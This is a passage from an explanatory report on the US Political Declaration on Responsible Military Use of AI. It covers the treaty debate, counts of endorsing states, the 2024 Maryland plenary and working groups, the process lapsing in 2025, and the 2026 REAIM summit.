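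Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the campaign, made the argument about wasted effort to the Geneva expert group in March 2023. Its advocacy director, Mary Wareham, said voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to look as though they are "doing something". If she is right, a voluntary code can be worse than none, because it gives a reluctant government an answer when critics ask what it has done. Wareham also feared that the American and Dutch texts would encourage investment in autonomous weapons, since both allow further development that complies with existing law and principles. She proposed leaving the Geneva forum, which decides by consensus. She said like-minded countries that decide by vote had negotiated strong treaties elsewhere in 15 months or less.

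Officials mainly replied that a government could support both the Declaration and the Geneva talks. The department said in March 2023 that it would keep promoting its Geneva proposal, and the American-backed draft articles of that May included a section on prohibited weapons. So the campaign was right that the Declaration contains no prohibitions, but wrong to treat this as a retreat from the American position in Geneva. It also overstated its complaint that the text ignored reliability and traceability, which the February practices on testing and auditability address.

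Stewart told Arms Control Today that she saw the Declaration and efforts towards a treaty as "consistent", and noted that the United States had supported Austria's UN resolution on autonomous weapons. The best evidence for her view is Austria, which endorsed the Declaration and agreed to chair one of its working groups even though it was among the leading advocates of a treaty.

### The factual parts of the dispute

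Both sides accept that the Declaration bans nothing and that nobody can enforce it. They disagree about its effects, and some of their claims can be compared with later events.

The Stop Killer Robots campaign's figures show growing support for a treaty and no sign that the Declaration drew support away. In February 2023 the campaign counted more than 80 states that wanted negotiations on new rules. In May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) told a meeting at the UN that more than 120 had publicly affirmed the need for a treaty. In between, 161 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, according to a timeline by Stop Killer Robots. The campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a lower figure, but that tally was made halfway through a single conference in November 2026, so it does not indicate a decline. The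 campaign has an interest in high counts, and none of these figures measures how hard each government was pushing. Support might also have grown faster without the Declaration.

The fear about investment is harder to test because it would be very difficult to separate the influence of a two-page declaration from that of the war in Ukraine, which was also driving development. Corder reported that in the month of the launch, Ukraine's digital minister was already calling fully autonomous drones "a logical and inevitable next step."

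The State Department's forecast that negotiations would fail has been correct so far in Geneva. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that the parties settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. But the title of Løvold's article also names the United States. Because the US government can and does block negotiations, its forecast that they would fail is not neutral.

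The outcome in Geneva also did not test Wareham's proposal, which was to negotiate somewhere else. Governments negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, and the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. Treaty supporters think such a ban is worth having because it stigmatises a weapon even among states that don't join. Stewart and Dean were betting that weaker rules would achieve more if the United States helped write them and followed them. Which approach is better depends partly on how much each kind of rule changes the behaviour of the strongest militaries, and neither side had much evidence about that for AI.

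## Recruiting endorsers and convening the plenary

The Declaration could become a norm only if other governments endorsed it. None had publicly done so by the end of October 2023. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. Most of them joined in the first two weeks of November 2023.

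| Date | Endorsing states, including the US | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 31 | DailyAI, using a State Department list |
| 13 November 2023 | 46 | State Department |
| January 2024 | 51 | Michael Horowitz of the Pentagon |
| Mid-March 2024 | 53 | A senior State Department official |
| 20 March 2024 | 54 | University of Maryland |
| End of December 2024 | 58 | Palayer and Bruun |

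Published counts of endorsers often differ by one, usually because only some include the United States. For 1 November, DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* counts 30 countries plus the United States, while Steene and Jenks give 32, perhaps because another government joined that day. The State Department's launch statement, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, names 45 governments besides the United States. A Pentagon news item republished by the 315th Airlift Wing gives 47, probably because it counts the United States twice.

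On 8 March 2024, Jenkins put the number of endorsers at 52. About a week later, the senior official counted 53 including the United States, so either another state had joined or Jenkins had left out her own country. In the State Department briefing that May, Dean referred both to "54 partners" who had joined the United States and to "54 endorsing states". The second phrase matches the University of Maryland count, which includes one government that endorsed during the plenary.

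The figure of 58 comes from the Bureau's web page and is consistent with the "almost 60" being cited by October. Palayer and Bruun do not specify whether it includes the United States, though the department's totals usually did. If it does, fifteen governments joined between 1 and 13 November 2023, and only twelve more joined over the following thirteen months.

### How officials approached other governments

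Little of the recruiting took place in public. In her London speech of 1 November, Harris appealed to states to join the Declaration. Dean later raised it on a trip to Singapore and Vietnam, where the other two subjects were the ban on chemical weapons and nuclear arms control. Singapore had already endorsed it, so Dean was there to keep a partner involved. Vietnam was not among the November endorsers.

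Officials could offer governments some practical help. Before the plenary, a senior official told Breaking Defense that the meetings would let less wealthy countries "get ahead of the issue" before they invested in military AI. A defence ministry that had never bought such a system could learn how the Pentagon tests one. This offer appealed to small states, but much less to large military powers with their own experts.

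### Who joined and who stayed out

The same official insisted that the endorsers were "not a US-NATO 'usual suspects' list". The November list only partly supports this. Of the 45 governments besides the United States, 36 were European, counting Türkiye, Cyprus, Georgia and Armenia, and most of the 36 belonged to NATO. Four were African: Liberia, Libya, Malawi and Morocco. None came from Latin America or the Caribbean, where many governments wanted a treaty instead.

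Later endorsers made the group more varied. By March 2024 they included Bahrain, New Zealand and Ukraine, and Depp also lists the Dominican Republic. Dean could therefore truthfully tell journalists in May that every UN regional group was represented, although this required only one endorser per group, and a single Caribbean government represented a region of 33 states. The endorsers varied more in military experience, ranging from San Marino to Ukraine, which was using AI in a major war.

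China, Russia, Iran and North Korea did not endorse the Declaration. Neither did India, despite years of American efforts to build closer defence ties, nor most Arab and Muslim-majority countries. The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies* also lists Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Israel as non-endorsers as of March 2024. DailyAI had suggested that Israel and Ukraine did not sign the previous November because both were using AI in their wars. That explanation fits Ukraine poorly, since it endorsed the Declaration within months while still fighting.

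Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, commended the State Department for pursuing the subject. But he called the endorsers a "hodgepodge of nations" sharing information rather than making policy, The Blaze reported. He added that the countries whose military AI "should worry us the most are not present".

When a journalist asked about China, Dean replied that the United States was open to "collaborative, constructive contributions from any country". This did not address Montgomery's concern that the Declaration could do little about Chinese or Russian systems while those governments stayed out. Horowitz gave a more practical response in January. According to DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new 'responsible AI' declaration*, he pointed to separate talks on AI safety that Biden and Xi had agreed to hold.

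China's record suggests that it declined to endorse the Declaration partly because the United States wrote it. China had supported the Call to Action at the first REAIM summit in 2023. It rejected the second summit's *Blueprint for Action* mainly because of its language on human involvement in nuclear decisions, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. The Declaration had contained no such language since November 2023, but China still did not endorse it. China may have had other objections to the text.

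### Two days at the University of Maryland

The State Department had promised a meeting of endorsing states in the first quarter of 2024. In January Horowitz spoke of the first half of the year, and neither department would tell DefenseScoop why the date seemed to have slipped. The plenary took place on 19 and 20 March, just within the original schedule.

The senior official had expected more than 100 people from at least 42 endorsing states, but 161 representatives of 60 countries took part, some online. According to Breaking Defense, 46 of the 60 were endorsing states, including the United States, and 14 were observers that had not endorsed the Declaration. Eight endorsing states therefore did not take part. The number of endorsers rose by only four between the plenary and the end of the year, so at most four of the observers joined in that time.

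The delegations included military officers and civilians, some from national science and technology agencies. The senior official said the invitation itself had been useful because each government had to decide which agencies should attend. That may have been one of the meeting's more practical effects in countries where nobody was yet responsible for military AI.

The State Department and the Pentagon organised the plenary with the university's Center for International and Security Studies. In her opening remarks, Stewart said it was fitting to begin at an institution doing technical work on AI "rather than a more traditional diplomatic setting". According to the university's account, the department chose the venue partly to symbolise partnership between government and other sectors. Academics and a member of Congress spoke at the plenary, but the published accounts mention no campaign groups.

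Jenkins had no recorded role in the meeting, where Stewart and Mortelmans gave the keynotes. The university's account mentions her only as the official who had announced the Declaration. She may have attended without speaking, but there is no evidence that she was there.

Much of the programme drew on the Pentagon's own work. Staff from its Chief Digital and AI Office presented the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online guide the office had released publicly in November 2023. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, walked delegates through it and took questions. He later told an industry panel that the feedback had been "incredibly positive", though he was judging his own work. Johnson also said that the remaining task was to turn general principles into tests and measurements that a military could use to show it was following them.

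South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands described the policies they were developing to carry out the measures, and Dean also praised the contributions of Japan and Singapore. Mortelmans singled out Ukraine's experience of using AI and autonomy in a war, which the United States could not match.

Delegates discussed unintended bias several times. According to the university's account, bias is more serious in a military system than in most others because biased data could lead the system to mistake civilians for combatants, with deadly results.

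Congressman Ted Lieu, co-chair of a new House task force on AI, discussed a related difficulty with Nancy Gallagher, the center's director. He warned that algorithms "are not designed to seek the truth" and that even their developers cannot see how the most advanced models reach their answers. This complicates the Declaration's measure on auditability, because a defence ministry can keep good records of a model's data and methods and still be unable to explain why the model identified a particular vehicle as a target.

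Paul Lopata, a researcher at the university's intelligence and security laboratory and formerly the Pentagon's principal director for quantum science, described a field experiment in which several AI agents shared information and worked together. He also discussed the difficulty of governing technologies with both civilian and military uses.

### The three working groups

The plenary set up three working groups to continue the work for a year. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), lists the same five chairing countries as Breaking Defense.

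| Group | Leads | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Defined uses, testing, safeguards |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Care by personnel, auditability, training |
| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews, senior oversight, unintended bias |

Together, the groups covered nine of the Declaration's ten measures. None covered Measure A, under which military organisations adopt principles and put them into practice, perhaps because that is the purpose of the whole effort.

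The Americans took the most technical group, where Mortelmans said they had a "particular comparative advantage". Austria initially led without a partner a group that would discuss legal reviews, the subject closest to its campaign for a treaty. Any endorsing state could take part in any group.

The senior official had outlined a yearly cycle. Small groups of states would hold workshops, expert exchanges and wargames, then report to a plenary, which would record the lessons and set the next year's agenda. Other endorsing states would host these plenaries. The second was due in 2025, at a place still to be decided.

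It was a sensible design for an agreement with no enforcement, because a government that had to tell the others each year how it tested its systems would at least have felt some pressure to have something to report. But that pressure depended on somebody continuing to organise the meetings.

### What the groups produced

There is little public evidence of what the groups produced. Palayer and Bruun describe the groups' tasks as exchanging technical information, sharing good practice and developing technical standards. On 29 October 2024, a little over seven months after the plenary, supporters of the Declaration held a side event at the United Nations. Its subtitle was "Delivering Concrete Solutions", and UN Web TV advertised it as a chance to learn how endorsing states were "putting principles into action". Neither that description nor Palayer and Bruun's chapter identifies any standard,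 manual or report that the groups had completed.

Some work clearly took place. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, by Horowitz and Kahn (February 2026), refers to capacity-building "previously done" under the Declaration but gives no details. Horowitz helped to create the Declaration and was in a position to know. The groups may have been useful to the officials who took part even without publishing anything, but governments that missed the meetings had nothing from them to use.

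### The end of the process in 2025

The second plenary almost certainly never took place. Just Security reported in February 2026 that the Declaration's process had stopped when the administration changed in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), the next edition of the same yearbook chapter, surveys the year's diplomacy on military AI and records no such meeting. The European Union still called the work under the Declaration a "valuable contribution" in its 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General, but it did not take over the process. None of these accounts reports that the United States formally withdrew its endorsement.

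The Bureau continued for a few months after Jenkins and Stewart left, and it still worked on military AI in March 2025. At a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025), the subcommittee's chairman, Keith Self, listed the "stability and control of emerging military technologies, including AI" among the Bureau's responsibilities. The senior Democrat, William Keating, warned that the Bureau could lose irreplaceable specialists in planned job cuts.

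The Bureau's merger in July 2025 does not by itself explain why the process stopped. The department had already reorganized these offices four times since the late 1990s, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*. A new bureau could have taken over the working groups along with responsibility for military AI.

The administration had different priorities. In his 2026 testimony, DiNanno told senators that the new Bureau of Emerging Threats promotes American AI security as the "international gold standard" and penalizes adversaries that misuse AI. He also argued that arms control agreements without verification and enforcement offer only "the illusion of security". He was talking mainly about nuclear treaties, but the Declaration has no provisions for verification or enforcement.

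American votes at the United Nations also changed. In 2024 the United States supported a Dutch and South Korean resolution on AI in the military domain. In the General Assembly in December 2025, it voted against the successor resolution, which set up only three days of informal discussion in Geneva. Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi also voted against it, while 167 states voted in favour. The administration had already opposed the text in committee, saying that it risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American forces.

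In January 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that Just Security contrasts with earlier American policy. The strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" and permits "any lawful use" of the technology. The Declaration required governments to comply with the law and also called for testing, training and senior oversight beyond what the law clearly requires.

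### The 2026 summit in A Coruña

The third REAIM summit, held in Spain on 4 and 5 February 2026, produced its own non-binding document, *Pathways to Action*. It is separate from the Declaration, so a government could support either one without the other. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reported that 35 of the 85 states attending had signed, but not the United States or China. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reported that the number had reached 40 by 26 February, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45.

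The United States had supported both earlier summit documents. Its refusal to support this one fits better with the administration's general opposition to international rules on AI than with an objection to the document's tone. The opening paragraph of the REAIM text states that military AI can improve the protection of civilians and compliance with humanitarian law, much as Jenkins had argued in The Hague.

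Delegates told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible use but fear falling behind their rivals.

Even so, many of the governments that Washington had recruited were prepared to continue without it. Of the 45 states on Spain's list, 34 had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023. The other 11 included Chile, Ecuador and Panama, from a region with no endorsers at that time, as well as Ghana, Kenya, Senegal and nuclear-armed Pakistan. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had endorsed the Declaration but were not on Spain's list.

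Horowitz and Kahn want the REAIM summits to take over the practical help that the Declaration's meetings had offered, with middle powers in charge. *Pathways to Action*, the 2026 summit document, does not set up a way to do this. An expert commission created after the first summit had recommended a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of specialists to share knowledge, but RSIS notes that the document includes neither. The 2026 summit also ended without naming a host for the next one.
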